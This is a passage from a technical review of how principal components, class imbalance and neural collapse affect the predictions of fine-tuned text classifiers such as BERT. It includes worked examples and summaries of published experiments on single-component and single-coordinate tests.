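When many parts of a model each contribute a little to an answer, every part can look unimportant. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how language models with three to four billion parameters classify sentences from labelled examples in a prompt. They broke the answer's logit into contributions from the feed-forward modules and the attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. These contributions summed to within 0.05 of the model's own logit. No attention head directly contributed more than 0.2, so it took at least seven heads to add up to a logit of 1.3. Testing those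 heads one at a time and recording only whether the label changed would probably make many of them look useless.

Contributions can also cancel. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) breaks down the margin by which a language model prefers one word over another. In one case, features related to verifying and checking added 3.5 to the margin at the final layer, but other features offset most of this, so the layer added 0.7 overall. The sum of all contributions differed from the true margin of 4.31 by 0.04 because the method has to approximate a normalisation step before the output layer. Principal components taken directly before a linear head don't require this approximation.

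A class can be common in the data even if it is never the most probable prediction. *Measuring Coping in Parents of Children with Disabilities* fits a one-dimensional model to ratings on a four-point scale. "Moderately helpful" was not the most probable rating at any point along the dimension, so a program that always predicted the most probable rating would never have chosen it, even though the model gave it some probability. The researchers merged it with the rating below, which suited their questionnaire, but an analyst explaining a classifier can't merge two complaint categories just because one component fails to separate them.

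*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* reports that the head of a prompted language model can also make poor use of information that a probe would find. The difference between two labels' logits depends only on the hidden state's position along one direction, the difference between the labels' weight vectors. In a plot of restaurant reviews, that direction separated positive from negative texts poorly. Assigning each text to the class with the nearest average hidden state, using 16 labelled examples per class, raised macro-F1 by roughly 20% over the strongest alternative across six models and ten datasets. The mismatch is likely to be smaller in a fine-tuned classifier, but it could still be large on an individual component, since training only optimizes the head's predictions from the sum of all components.

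### Reporting slopes and margins

Predicted labels alone leave out much of what a component does. For the example text, component 2 raises the probability of C from 10% at the mean hidden state to 35%, but the predicted label stays at A.

Analysts run into the same problem with activation patching, a technique that replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda warn that accuracy and other all-or-nothing measures can miss important contributors that don't push the answer over a threshold, and can attribute the whole effect to whichever contributor happens to do so. Probabilities are better, but the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probabilities can also hide a component that works against an answer,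 because, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out, a demoted answer and an average one may both have a probability close to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda trust differences between logits most.

The keep-only test should therefore come with a table of slopes for each component, beside the counts of predicted labels. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the prediction, so raw slopes can be misleading. Revuelta and Ximénez describe a correction that subtracts the average slope over the classes. On component 2 the slopes are 0, −1 and 2.5, with an average of 0.5, so the adjusted slopes are −0.5, −1.5 and 2. A higher score on this component therefore lowers A's logit relative to the class average, even though A's raw slope is zero. Multiplying the slopes by the standard deviation of the scores, √λ_k, gives the effect of a typical change and makes components with different spreads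 comparable.

Margins belong in the report too. A component changes the margin of class c over class j by

z_k (s_c − s_j)

and for a linear head this change is the same whichever other components the analyst keeps. The effect on the label has no such stability. Averaging the change over the true examples of each class shows which rivals a component helps the class to beat. It is also worth looking at the two logits separately, since a margin can grow because the right class rises or because the wrong class falls. In the example, 1.0 of the 1.8 that component 1 adds to C's margin over A comes from lowering A.

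With many classes, a full table of pairs becomes unwieldy. For ten classes, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the average logit of the other nine from the logit of the original prediction, and also reports how often the top answer changes. This difference is convenient but can mislead. For the example text, component 2 alone puts C's logit 0.55 above the average of A and B, yet A still has the highest logit, because B's very low logit reduces the average. The margin over the strongest rival avoids this problem.

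### Why more classes need more dimensions

Only differences between logits affect a prediction, and m classes have m − 1 independent differences. A head needs m − 1 dimensions to set them all freely. With a single component, all the differences depend on one score.

Grivas and colleagues count the rankings of classes by logit that a linear head with constants can produce. Along one component, each pair of the m classes swaps places at most once, so the head can produce at most 1 + m(m − 1)/2 rankings.

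| Classes | All possible rankings | One dimension | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 18 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 46 | 96 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 46 | 916 | 10,366 |

Component 1 in the worked example produces four of the six rankings of A, B and C. The two missing rankings have C first.

A classifier only has to rank the right class first, though, and one dimension can be enough for that. For example, five classes could have slopes −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and mean logits 0, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0. Each class then has the highest logit at the scores closest to its slope, with boundaries at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The same construction works for any number of classes.

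The classes become crowded as more of them share one component. In the middle of its interval, each of the five classes has a logit 0.5 above the next highest. Fitting nine classes into the same range of slopes and scores halves the spacing and cuts this margin to 0.125, so small variations between texts would cause many more mistakes. Extra dimensions reduce the crowding because each class can separate from the others in its own direction. The mean logits also have to follow a precise pattern for every class to have the highest logit in some interval, and training a head on the full hidden state does not particularly favor that pattern along one component.

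Research on document search also distinguishes ranking the right item first from doing so by a clear margin. A search model often scores documents by taking the dot product of a query vector with each document's vector, much as a head scores classes. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) reports that a bound on the necessary dimension that ignores margins depends only on how many documents are relevant to each query, not on the size of the collection, and therefore calls this a weaker requirement.

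In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) state that the best training accuracy a linear classifier can reach increases with the rank of its input vectors and levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes. In part of their argument, they treat the task as a set of separate classifiers, each of which distinguishes one class from the rest. On a single component, such a classifier can only cut off one end of the line, so it can isolate an outermost class but none of those in between. A head that compares the classes with each other can do better, as the five-class example shows. Their result is best read as a reason to expect gains from extra dimensions, not as the minimum number of components needed for the head to predict every class.

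The limit is tighter when a text can have several labels at once. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023) finds that when a classifier decides on each label separately, a low-rank output layer can produce only a small subset of the possible label combinations. With one component, each label switches on or off at a single score, so n labels allow at most n + 1 combinations, or 11 of the 1,024 possible with ten labels.

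Complete models rarely have classes that they can never predict. Grivas and colleagues searched 150 language and translation models for tokens that could never be the top prediction and found some in only 13, all of them translation models. The affected tokens were rare and mostly meaningless fragments. BERT had none, although its output layer scores about 30,000 tokens using at most 1,024 dimensions. For heads with random weights and 10,000 classes, they expected no such classes above about 30 dimensions. A three-class head on a 768-dimensional hidden state has far more dimensions than it needs, so if it can never predict a class from one component, the likely cause is the restriction to that component.

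## Why common and rare classes fall on different components

PCA ranks directions by variance, and a rare class adds little variance even if its hidden states lie far from all the others. The leading components therefore tend to describe differences among texts from common classes, and the direction that separates a rare class tends to come later. Class sizes also affect where training places each class's hidden states. Theories of very long training predict these positions exactly, so an analyst can work out what each component would predict in the ideal case.

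### How class size affects variance

A hidden state differs from the overall mean μ for two reasons: it differs from the mean of its own class, and the class mean differs from μ. Write μ_c for the mean hidden state of class c and p_c for the class's share of the texts. The covariance matrix splits exactly into

S = S_W + S_B

The within-class part, S_W, is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all texts, where μ_c is the mean of each text's own class. The between-class part is

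S_B = Σ p_c (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ

so each class counts in proportion to its size. With m classes, S_B has variance along at most m − 1 perpendicular directions. A classifier with three complaint categories has at most two such directions out of 768. All the variance elsewhere comes from differences between texts of the same class, such as their length or style.

With two groups, S_B reduces to a single number. Suppose one group makes up a share p of the texts, and its mean lies a distance D from the mean of the rest. The overall mean lies between them, (1 − p)D from the group and pD from the rest, so the between-class variance is

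p × (1 − p)²D² + (1 − p) × p²D² = p(1 − p)D²

Two equal classes whose means are 4 apart contribute 0.25 × 16 = 4 to the variance. A class with 1% of the texts and a mean 10 away from the rest contributes only 0.0099 × 100 = 0.99. Its mean would have to be about 20 away to contribute 4. Payday loans make up 0.06% of the complaints in the three 2025 categories, so their mean would have to be about 81 away.

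In an example dataset, two common classes each have 49.5% of the texts, and a rare class has the other 1%. The means of the common classes are 4 apart. The mean of the rare class is 10 from their midpoint, in a direction perpendicular to the line between them. Within each class, the variance is 3 along a direction related to text length and 1 in every other direction.

| What varies along the direction | Variance over all texts | Variance with classes weighted equally |
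|---|---|---|
| One common class against the other | 4.96 | 3.67 |
| Text length | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Rare class against common classes | 1.99 | 23.22 |

When the principal components are computed from all texts, the rare class's direction is the third component, behind one unrelated to the classes. The rare texts' scores on the first component average zero, so a rank-1 reconstruction from that component leaves most of them near the mean hidden state, where the head usually predicts a common class. If the rare class made up 3% of the texts, its direction would rank second, and above 4% it would rank first.

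Real components rarely separate differences between classes cleanly from differences in length, because PCA finds the eigenvectors of the sum S_W + S_B.

### Refitting PCA on balanced classes

The last column of the table shows the results when every class has the same weight in PCA. The rare class's direction moves from third place to first, although the classifier's weights and predictions do not change. The mean also moves along that direction, from 0.1 to 3.3, and the mean logits change with it.

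An analyst can balance the classes by sampling equal numbers of texts from each or by weighting every text by the inverse of its class's size. Equal sampling discards most of the data. If the smallest of three classes has 20 texts, the sample has 60, and at most 59 components can have any variance. Weighting keeps all the texts, but chance differences among those 20 make up a third of the within-class covariance. These differences span at most 19 directions and can easily produce a large component that does not carry over to new texts. In either case, the analyst should check the components on held-out examples of the rare class.

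Both fits are valid. PCA on all texts describes the variation that occurs when the classifier is in use, while balanced PCA gives more weight to the distinctions between classes. If a rare class moves to an early component after balancing, it was on a late one because it had few texts. If it stays on a late component, its mean is probably close to another class's mean.

The closeness of classes matters in *LiteEmbed* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026), a method for adding new classes to CLIP. CLIP represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, and *LiteEmbed* applied PCA to its vectors for the names of animals, vehicles and foods. On the first component, names from different categories, such as "British Shorthair" and "SUV", were much further apart than two cat breeds, such as "Maine Coon" and "Bengal". On the fourth, the distances between categories shrank and the fine distinctions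 dominated. The variance formula explains why this can happen even when no class is rare. Broad categories divide the names into large groups whose means are far apart, whereas two breeds involve only a few names that are close together.

Agarwal and colleagues used this pattern to fit a vector for a new class from a few images. Their method keeps the vector close to related categories along the high-variance components and pushes it away from similar classes along the low-variance ones. With four images per class, accuracy was on average 14% higher than with the next-best method. The method also matches the vector to the images, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using the components this way. The vectors represented class names in a general model, so the experiment doesn't show that a fine-tuned text classifier has the same order. Complaints about payday loans may resemble complaints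 about other loans, and the experiment suggests that this could also put payday loans on a late component.

### Balanced classes after very long training

So far the positions of the class means have been given. They are a result of training, and the best-known account of them comes from image classifiers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) continued training well after the classifiers had stopped making mistakes on the training data. With equally large classes, they found four regularities, which together they called neural collapse:

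- The hidden states of each class converge to the class mean.
- The class means end up at equal distances from the overall mean, with equal angles between them that are as wide as possible.
- Each class's weight vector in the head points in the same direction as its class mean.
- The head predicts the class with the nearest mean.

For m classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is −1/(m − 1). Three means form an equilateral triangle with angles of 120° at its centre, and four form a regular tetrahedron with angles of 109.5°.

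Under full neural collapse, S_W is zero and S_B has m − 1 equal eigenvalues. Because these eigenvalues are equal, they don't determine a unique set of perpendicular directions, so the components PCA returns can be unstable. The count of m − 1 matches Matton and de Oliveira's BERT results for two and 14 classes, but with four classes they saw four components grow instead of the predicted three.

### Minority collapse

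Class imbalance breaks the symmetry. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified classifier without an encoder in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. Each training example has its own hidden state, which training adjusts directly, and a linear head without bias terms turns it into logits. The only constraints are limits on the average squared length of the hidden states and of the head's weight vectors. These limits stand in for weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

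Fang and colleagues proved that, for balanced classes, every solution with the lowest cross-entropy loss has the geometry of neural collapse. For imbalanced classes, they had no formula for the solution and found it numerically, giving all majority classes one size and all minority classes another. As the imbalance ratio R rose, the angles between the minority classes' weight vectors shrank, and above a certain ratio the vectors were identical. Fang and colleagues called this minority collapse. Majority examples dominate the loss, so when vector lengths are limited, the loss is lowest if the head separates the majority classes well at the expense of the minority ones.

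They proved that the minority vectors converge as R tends to infinity, but found the finite threshold from numerical solutions. Hong and Ling later derived the threshold's exact value, according to *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

Fang and colleagues then trained two kinds of image network on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10 (pictures of animals and vehicles), which have ten classes each. They left three, five or seven classes at full size, with 5,000 or 6,000 images per class, cut the others by a factor of R, and trained for 350 epochs, or passes through the data. The angles between the minority weight vectors fell to zero once R reached a value close to the predicted threshold. In another test, they kept the minority classes at five or six images each and added majority images. Accuracy on new minority images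 was worse at R = 1,000, although the minority training data had not changed.

When minority collapse gives classes identical weight vectors, those classes have identical slopes on every component, so neither a rank-1 reconstruction nor the full hidden state can separate them. An analyst should check the full model's per-class recall before running the keep-only test. If the full model never distinguishes prepaid cards from payday loans, the test can't show which component separates them.

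### The geometry of unequal classes

*Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) analyses a similar simplified classifier, but assumes that it classifies every training example correctly and that the penalty on large weights and hidden states shrinks towards zero. The paper solves for the smallest weights and hidden states for which the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least 1. With m classes, the optimal logits are 1 − 1/m for the correct class and −1/m for each of the others, whatever the imbalance ratio. With four classes, these are 0.75 and −0.25.

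The hidden states depend on R. They come from the singular value decomposition of the matrix of optimal logits, which has a row for each class and a column for each training example. The smallest weights and hidden states that produce these logits are each scaled, along every singular direction, by the square root of the singular value. All examples of a class still have the same hidden state. But the majority classes have longer weight vectors and shorter hidden states than the minority classes, and weight vectors no longer point in the same directions as class means. With two classes, or with balanced classes, the result reduces to ordinary neural collapse.

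In this theory, the minority classes remain distinct at any finite R, which seems to contradict minority collapse. The results differ because of the penalty. The theory assumes perfect training accuracy, which rules out merging because a classifier with merged minority weight vectors can't label its minority training examples correctly. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that merging doesn't occur at finite R if the penalty is small enough, though the minority vectors converge slowly as R grows without limit.

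They tested their predictions with two kinds of image network on CIFAR10, FashionMNIST and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Half the classes were majority classes, R was 1, 5, 10 or 100, and training again lasted 350 epochs. The networks moved closer to the predicted geometry during training, and matched it better than they matched the balanced geometry. The hidden states matched it less well than the head's weights did, and convergence was slower at higher R.

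### A calculation with four classes

The formulas make it possible to calculate what a keep-only test would find in this idealised model. Take two majority classes with ten texts each and two minority classes with one text each, so R = 10. The logit matrix has 22 columns, and its singular vectors correspond to three contrasts:

- between the two majority classes, with singular value √R = 3.16
- between the majority and minority classes, with singular value √((R + 1)/2) = 2.35
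- between the two minority classes, with singular value 1

The hidden states have one coordinate for each contrast.

| Class | Majority contrast | Majority against minority | Minority contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority 1 | 0.398 | −0.326 | 0 |
| Majority 2 | −0.398 | −0.326 | 0 |
| Minority 1 | 0 | 0.326 | 0.707 |
| Minority 2 | 0 | 0.326 | −0.707 |

The minority classes are further apart than the majority classes (1.41 against 0.80), but the majority contrast has the largest total of squared coordinates because 20 texts contribute to it and only two contribute to the minority contrast. The totals are 3.16, 2.35 and 1. They equal the singular values, and also the eigenvalues of uncentred PCA multiplied by the number of texts.

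Centring changes the order. The mean hidden state is (0, −0.267, 0), since most texts belong to the majority classes. Subtracting it removes 22 × 0.267² = 1.57 from the middle total and leaves the others alone. What remains is

2R / ((R + 1)√((R + 1)/2)) = 0.78

so the contrast between majority and minority classes drops to last place. This happens whenever R is above 2 + √5, or about 4.2. The principal components are then v_1, the majority contrast, with 64% of the variance; v_2, the minority contrast, with 20%; and v_3, majority against minority, with 16%.

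The next table gives the logits for a text from the first minority class. Each component row includes the mean.

| Input to the head | Majority 1 | Majority 2 | Minority 1 | Minority 2 | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean hidden state | 0.205 | 0.205 | −0.205 | −0.205 | Majority classes tie |
| v_1 only | 0.205 | 0.205 | −0.205 | −0.205 | Majority classes tie |
| v_2 only | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.295 | −0.705 | Minority 1 |
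| v_3 only | −0.250 | −0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | Minority classes tie |
| Full hidden state | −0.250 | −0.250 | 0.750 | −0.250 | Minority 1 |

For a text from a minority class, only v_2 gives the right answer by itself. For a text from the first majority class, v_1 gives the right answer, and v_2 leaves the two majority classes tied. In this model, v_1 therefore has 100% recall on both majority classes and never predicts a minority class, while v_2 has 100% recall on both minority classes.

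The minority-class result is less secure than the majority-class one. On v_2, the correct minority class leads by only 0.09, compared with 1 in the full model. On v_1, the correct majority class leads by 0.91. In general, the leads are 1/(R + 1) for minority classes and R/(R + 1) for majority classes, because the mean logits are higher for the majority classes. At R = 100, the minority lead would be about 0.01, so even slight variation within a class could cause errors.

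Refitting PCA with equal class weights makes the minority contrast the first component. It also moves the mean to zero, which makes all four mean logits equal and raises the minority lead on that contrast from 0.09 to 0.5.

Training with equal class weights has a different effect. Li and colleagues proved that if the loss is averaged within each class and then over the classes, its minimum has the balanced geometry of neural collapse even when the data is imbalanced. Their proof assumes hidden states and weight vectors of fixed length. The classes are symmetric at this minimum, but PCA on all the texts still reflects how many texts each class has. The table below compares the shares of variance for the same four classes at R = 10.

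| Contrast | Ordinary loss, PCA on all texts | Ordinary loss, balanced PCA | Class-averaged loss, PCA on all texts | Class-averaged loss, balanced PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority 1 against majority 2 | 64% | 18% | 78% | 33% |
| Minority 1 against minority 2 | 20% | 57% | 8% | 33% |
| Majority against minority | 16% | 24% | 14% | 33% |

So an analyst can learn little about a class from the number of its component without also knowing the training loss and the mix of texts used for PCA.

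The first component does not always belong to the common classes. The complaints example has one majority class, credit reporting, and two minority classes. If the minority classes were equally large, the same theory would put the contrast between them on the first component for any R above about 8. With only one majority class, there is no contrast between majority classes, and the mean absorbs most of the contrast between credit reporting and the other two.

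### How fine-tuned text classifiers differ

These calculations describe an end state that ordinary fine-tuning may never reach. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list the usual conditions for neural collapse: few classes relative to the size of the hidden state, equal class sizes, consistent labels, and training that continues after the model classifies every training example correctly. A complaint classifier easily meets the condition on the number of classes, but its class sizes are unequal. It may well fail the other two conditions, since complaints can fit more than one category and fine-tuning usually lasts only a few epochs.

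Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on text classifiers in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in three classes. The classes are unequal in size in CivilComments and equal in MultiNLI. They tracked collapse by measuring the ratio of within-class to between-class variation, which should fall to zero. The ratio dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on the training data and on held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

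This is good evidence against full collapse in ordinary fine-tuning, but the classification token, whose hidden state goes to the head, could collapse further than the other tokens. The vectors that Hill and colleagues measured seem to include the hidden states of every token, since they had 168,960 numbers for CivilComments (220 × 768) and 98,304 for MultiNLI (128 × 768).

Zhou and Srikumar counted 51 clusters on TREC-50 after fine-tuning, one more than its 50 labels, so a linear classifier could not separate the classes perfectly. Full collapse would have given 50 clusters, but the count doesn't measure how tightly each cluster is packed.

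The degree of collapse also depends on the task. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in earlier image experiments, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance ranged from about 0.0001 for handwritten digits to more than 1 for a difficult set of photographs. Even modest within-class variation would change the order of the components in the four-class calculation, where the variance per text is 0.144 on v_1, 0.045 on v_2 and 0.035 on v_3. A direction related to text length with a variance of 0.05, less than a quarter of the total between-class variance, would push v_2 and v_3 down one place each.

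Language models have extremely unequal classes, because each possible next token is a class. Wu and Papyan trained small language models on simple children's stories with 29,233 token classes. As the models grew and trained for longer, variation within the classes decreased, but the weight vectors did not become more closely aligned with the class means. If fine-tuned classifiers behave similarly, a component could separate two class means well while the head's slopes on it remain small. The language models predicted tokens and had more classes than dimensions, so the comparison with a three-class head is loose.

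*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the theoretical analysis to transformers such as BERT. But a short training run may stop before reaching the optimum, and what the model has learned by then depends on the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) finds that in linear models trained on imbalanced data, plain gradient descent learns the dominant components first. Adam, the optimiser most often used to fine-tune BERT, learns the components at more even rates and does slightly better on the worst class early in training. All the optimisers eventually reach the same solution. If this carries over to BERT, short fine-tuning with Adam should neglect rare classes less than plain gradient descent would.

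Class weighting can fall short of its theoretical optimum too. Hill and colleagues point out that giving minority examples more weight, or sampling them more often, can sharply lower accuracy on the hardest groups of comments in CivilComments. They attribute this drop to how training proceeds, since retraining only the last layer with balanced classes avoids it. The distinction is useful for a keep-only test because retraining the head changes the slopes and the mean logits but leaves every hidden state, and therefore every principal component, unchanged.

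Hidden states that look collapsed can still contain information about differences within a class. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu trained an image classifier on CIFAR10 after merging its ten classes into five. The hidden states of each merged class nearly coincided, but the small variation that remained reflected the structure of the original images. In a complaint classifier, the low-variance components might distinguish identity theft from reporting errors within the credit reporting class, even though the training labels don't separate the two.

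## Experiments on individual components in classifiers

No study found so far runs the keep-only test on a fine-tuned text classifier with classes of unequal size, though one may exist. A direct test would leave the trained head unchanged, feed it one principal component at a time, and report the recall for every class, large and small. The published experiments each cover part of this, so for now the evidence is indirect.

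Some studies apply PCA to fine-tuned text classifiers but only plot the results. *GPT-Sentinel* (2023) describes two detectors, built on RoBERTa and the language model T5, that were trained to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. In a PCA plot of their hidden states, the two kinds of text formed separate clusters. The researchers then read four texts that lay far from the rest, including a short car advertisement in very short paragraphs and a brief report on children's attitudes towards clowns. They suggested that the detectors might respond to paragraph length and perhaps to how informative a text is. Four texts are weak evidence for this, and the plot can't confirm it because it shows where the hidden states lie but not how the classification head responds when they move.

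*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) also uses PCA for two-dimensional plots. Its explanations come from a sparse autoencoder, which expresses each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

### How fine-tuning changes the leading components

In 2019, Matton and de Oliveira found that fine-tuning strengthens about as many components as there are classes, using datasets with two, four and 14 classes. On the film-review dataset, the first component's share of the variance grew by a quarter. On the news dataset, the shares of the first four components grew by factors of 1.3 to 3.7, while the fifth component's share fell by about a quarter.

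Shares of variance add up to 100%, so if the leading ones grow, some later ones must shrink. Only the point where the shares switch from growing to shrinking is informative, and three datasets give three such points. Matton and de Oliveira call the link with the number of classes a hypothesis and say they did not test it in depth. They also fitted PCA to sentences from Wikipedia, not to the reviews, news and encyclopedia entries that the models had learned to classify. The components therefore describe how each fine-tuned model's hidden states vary across general text. Wikipedia sentences have no majority or minority class in a film-review task, so the result can't show how class sizes affect the order of the components.

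A component with a large share of the hidden states' variance may still have little effect on the logits. Zhou, Lin and Ren (2021), in *IsoBN*, measured that effect. With a linear head, component k contributes

λ_k (w_c·v_k)²

to the variance of class c's logit, which is the component's eigenvalue times the square of the class's slope. On average, the first component accounted for over 90% of the variance of the logits throughout fine-tuning.

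This suggests that the first component alone would reproduce most of the large differences between texts. It is much weaker evidence about rare classes. Suppose one component raises a common class's logit by 2 on half of the texts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, which contributes a variance of 4. A second component raises a rare class's logit by 5, but only on the 1% of texts that belong to that class, so it contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 25 = 0.25. The first component then accounts for 94% of the total variance, even though the rare class depends entirely on the second.

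Zhou and colleagues also found that fine-tuning hardly changed the head. For RoBERTa on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the head's weights on the ten leading components before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.9997, where 1 means the same direction. A new head starts with random weights, so its slopes on these components come mostly from chance, and the encoder adapts to them. Two training runs that start from different random heads could give different slopes for what looks like the same component, so an analyst should repeat the keep-only test on several runs before drawing conclusions about a task.

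They consider the dominance of the first component a fault. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the same hidden states and found that the trained head gave the leading components more weight than the regression did, especially early in training. To correct this, they added a normalisation step before the head that shrinks coordinates which vary a lot or largely duplicate one another. On seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests, the average score rose from 81.37 to 82.36 for BERT and from 88.16 to 88.98 for RoBERTa. Most of the gain came from the small datasets. The improvement is consistent with components after the first containing useful information, though normalisation can also help training in other ways.

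### Classifying from a single coordinate

Several experiments keep a single raw coordinate of the hidden state, not a component score. A coordinate is a principal component only if it is uncorrelated with all the other coordinates. In the rectangle example, the variance is 73 along the first coordinate, 52 along the second and 100 along v_1. The coordinate with the highest variance lies 37° from v_1, so keeping it isn't the same as keeping the first component.

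Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, studied coordinates whose variance is at least five times the average. They fine-tuned eight models on five two-class GLUE tasks, using four random seeds. For each model, they used 500 training texts to find the highest-variance coordinate and its mean. To separate the classes, they tried thresholds on that coordinate up to 50 units above and below the mean, in steps of 0.5, and kept the one with the best training accuracy. They repeated the procedure for every other coordinate. The table gives the average accuracy over the five tasks.

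| Model | Full model | Highest-variance coordinate | Best coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 82.2% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 87.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% | 76.6% |
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 81.9% |

The first four models are encoders. The others are left-to-right language models that Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned as classifiers. In GPT-2 the highest-variance coordinate was almost as accurate as the full model, but in BERT and RoBERTa it was 14 and 17 percentage points less accurate. In each of these two encoders, a different coordinate came within 1.5 points of the full model. The last column may be slightly too favourable, because the best of several hundred coordinates probably did well partly by luck.

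The GPT-2 and BERT results may differ because variance is spread differently across their coordinates. The largest coordinate variance averaged 3,512 in fine-tuned GPT-2 and 4.87 in BERT. When a few coordinates vary as much as they do in GPT-2, v_1 probably lies close to one of them or mixes only those few, so the GPT-2 result is a fair guide to what the first component contains. In BERT, 62 different coordinates passed the five-times threshold in at least one run, and a principal component may well combine many of them.

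Both columns use a new threshold, which makes this a probe and not a keep-only test.

One of the five tasks has unequal classes. In MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, the majority class makes up 68.38% of the validation data, an imbalance ratio of 2.2. Pythia-160M's highest-variance coordinate reached 68.26% on this task, and Pythia-70M's reached 68.75%. A rule that always gave the majority answer would do about as well. BERT's coordinate reached 76.04%, but even this leaves the minority class's recall wide open. If the rule got every majority example right, recall for the minority class would be

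(76.04 − 68.38) / 31.62 = 24%

At the other extreme, the rule could correctly classify every minority example and 65% of the majority ones. Rudman and colleagues report only accuracy, so either could be true.

Accuracy is more informative when classes are equal in size, because it is then the average of the per-class recalls. Matton and de Oliveira's probe on one coordinate of fine-tuned BERT scored 83.6% on the four news classes. Perfect recall on three classes would give 75%, so the probe must have correctly classified at least 34% of the examples in every class. Their probe for the 14 encyclopedia classes scored 60.9%, which requires correct predictions in at least nine classes. One coordinate can therefore separate many classes when a new classifier sets the boundaries. The choice of coordinate also matters. About 7% of the 768 coordinates each gave over 93% accuracy on the film reviews,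 so removing any one of them would probably have lowered the model's accuracy only slightly.

### Keeping two coordinates and the trained head

*Few Dimensions are Enough* comes closer to the keep-only test because it uses the head that BERT was trained with. Fukuhata and Kano fine-tuned BERT on all 768 coordinates of the classification token's final vector, then set all but two coordinates to zero and ran the head. They sampled thousands of pairs of coordinates, chose the best pair on validation data, and evaluated it on test data.

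| Task | Classes | All 768 coordinates | Best sampled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (tone of film-review sentences) | 2 | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 2 | 90.1% | 89.0% |
| QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) | 2 | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 2 | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | 2 | 67.5% | 65.3% |
| MNLI (implied, contradicted or neither) | 3 | 83.2% | 75.1% |

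MNLI, the only task with three classes, lost the most accuracy. With three coordinates, its accuracy was 78.8%, still more than four points below the full model. This fits the argument that extra classes need extra dimensions, but it is only one task, and MNLI may be harder to compress for other reasons. Fukuhata and Kano also tried only 2,945 pairs on MNLI, compared with 14,726 on SST-2, so they may have missed a better pair.

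Here too, the averages can hide a weak class. The three MNLI classes are equal in size, so the model could reach 75.1% accuracy while correctly classifying only 25% of one class and all of the other two.

The method sets the unused coordinates to zero instead of their means. Each logit therefore loses the average contribution of 766 coordinates, as in the uncentred reconstruction, which can shift the balance between the classes. A second experiment in the same study may show this effect. Fukuhata and Kano took the ten best sets of three coordinates, deleted one coordinate at a time, and identified the five whose deletion lowered accuracy most. They then ran the head on every pair of those five.

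On MRPC, all four coordinate pairs that included coordinate 591 scored between 75.3% and 76.0%. The six pairs without it scored between 27.7% and 57.6%, and 28% is far worse than guessing in a two-class task. The missing mean probably shifted the logits so far that the head gave nearly every sentence pair the minority label. Adding the mean back might have prevented this, and a table of predictions by class would have shown whether this explanation is right.

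The same experiment shows that a coordinate can matter in one combination and be of little use in another. On QNLI, the best pair of coordinates that a search by deletion had identified as important reached 73.2%, while the best randomly sampled pair reached 87.9%, so the search had missed coordinates that worked better together.

Fukuhata and Kano also passed coordinates from earlier layers directly to the head. Using layer 11 instead of layer 12, the last layer, substantially reduced accuracy on MNLI, QNLI and RTE but made little difference on the other tasks. A result for one layer therefore can't be assumed to hold for an adjacent layer, even with the same head and the same coordinates.

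### Removing the strongest and weakest directions

*How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) reports the clearest removal experiment on fine-tuned encoders. Earlier research had found that deleting a few leading principal components often improves the hidden states of a model that has not been fine-tuned. Rajaee and Pilehvar tested whether this still holds after fine-tuning.

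Their task, STS-B, is to rate how similar two sentences are from 0 to 5. It has no classes, and their model had no classification head. They averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens and took the cosine similarity of the two averages as the model's answer. The score is the rank correlation between these answers and human ratings, multiplied by 100.

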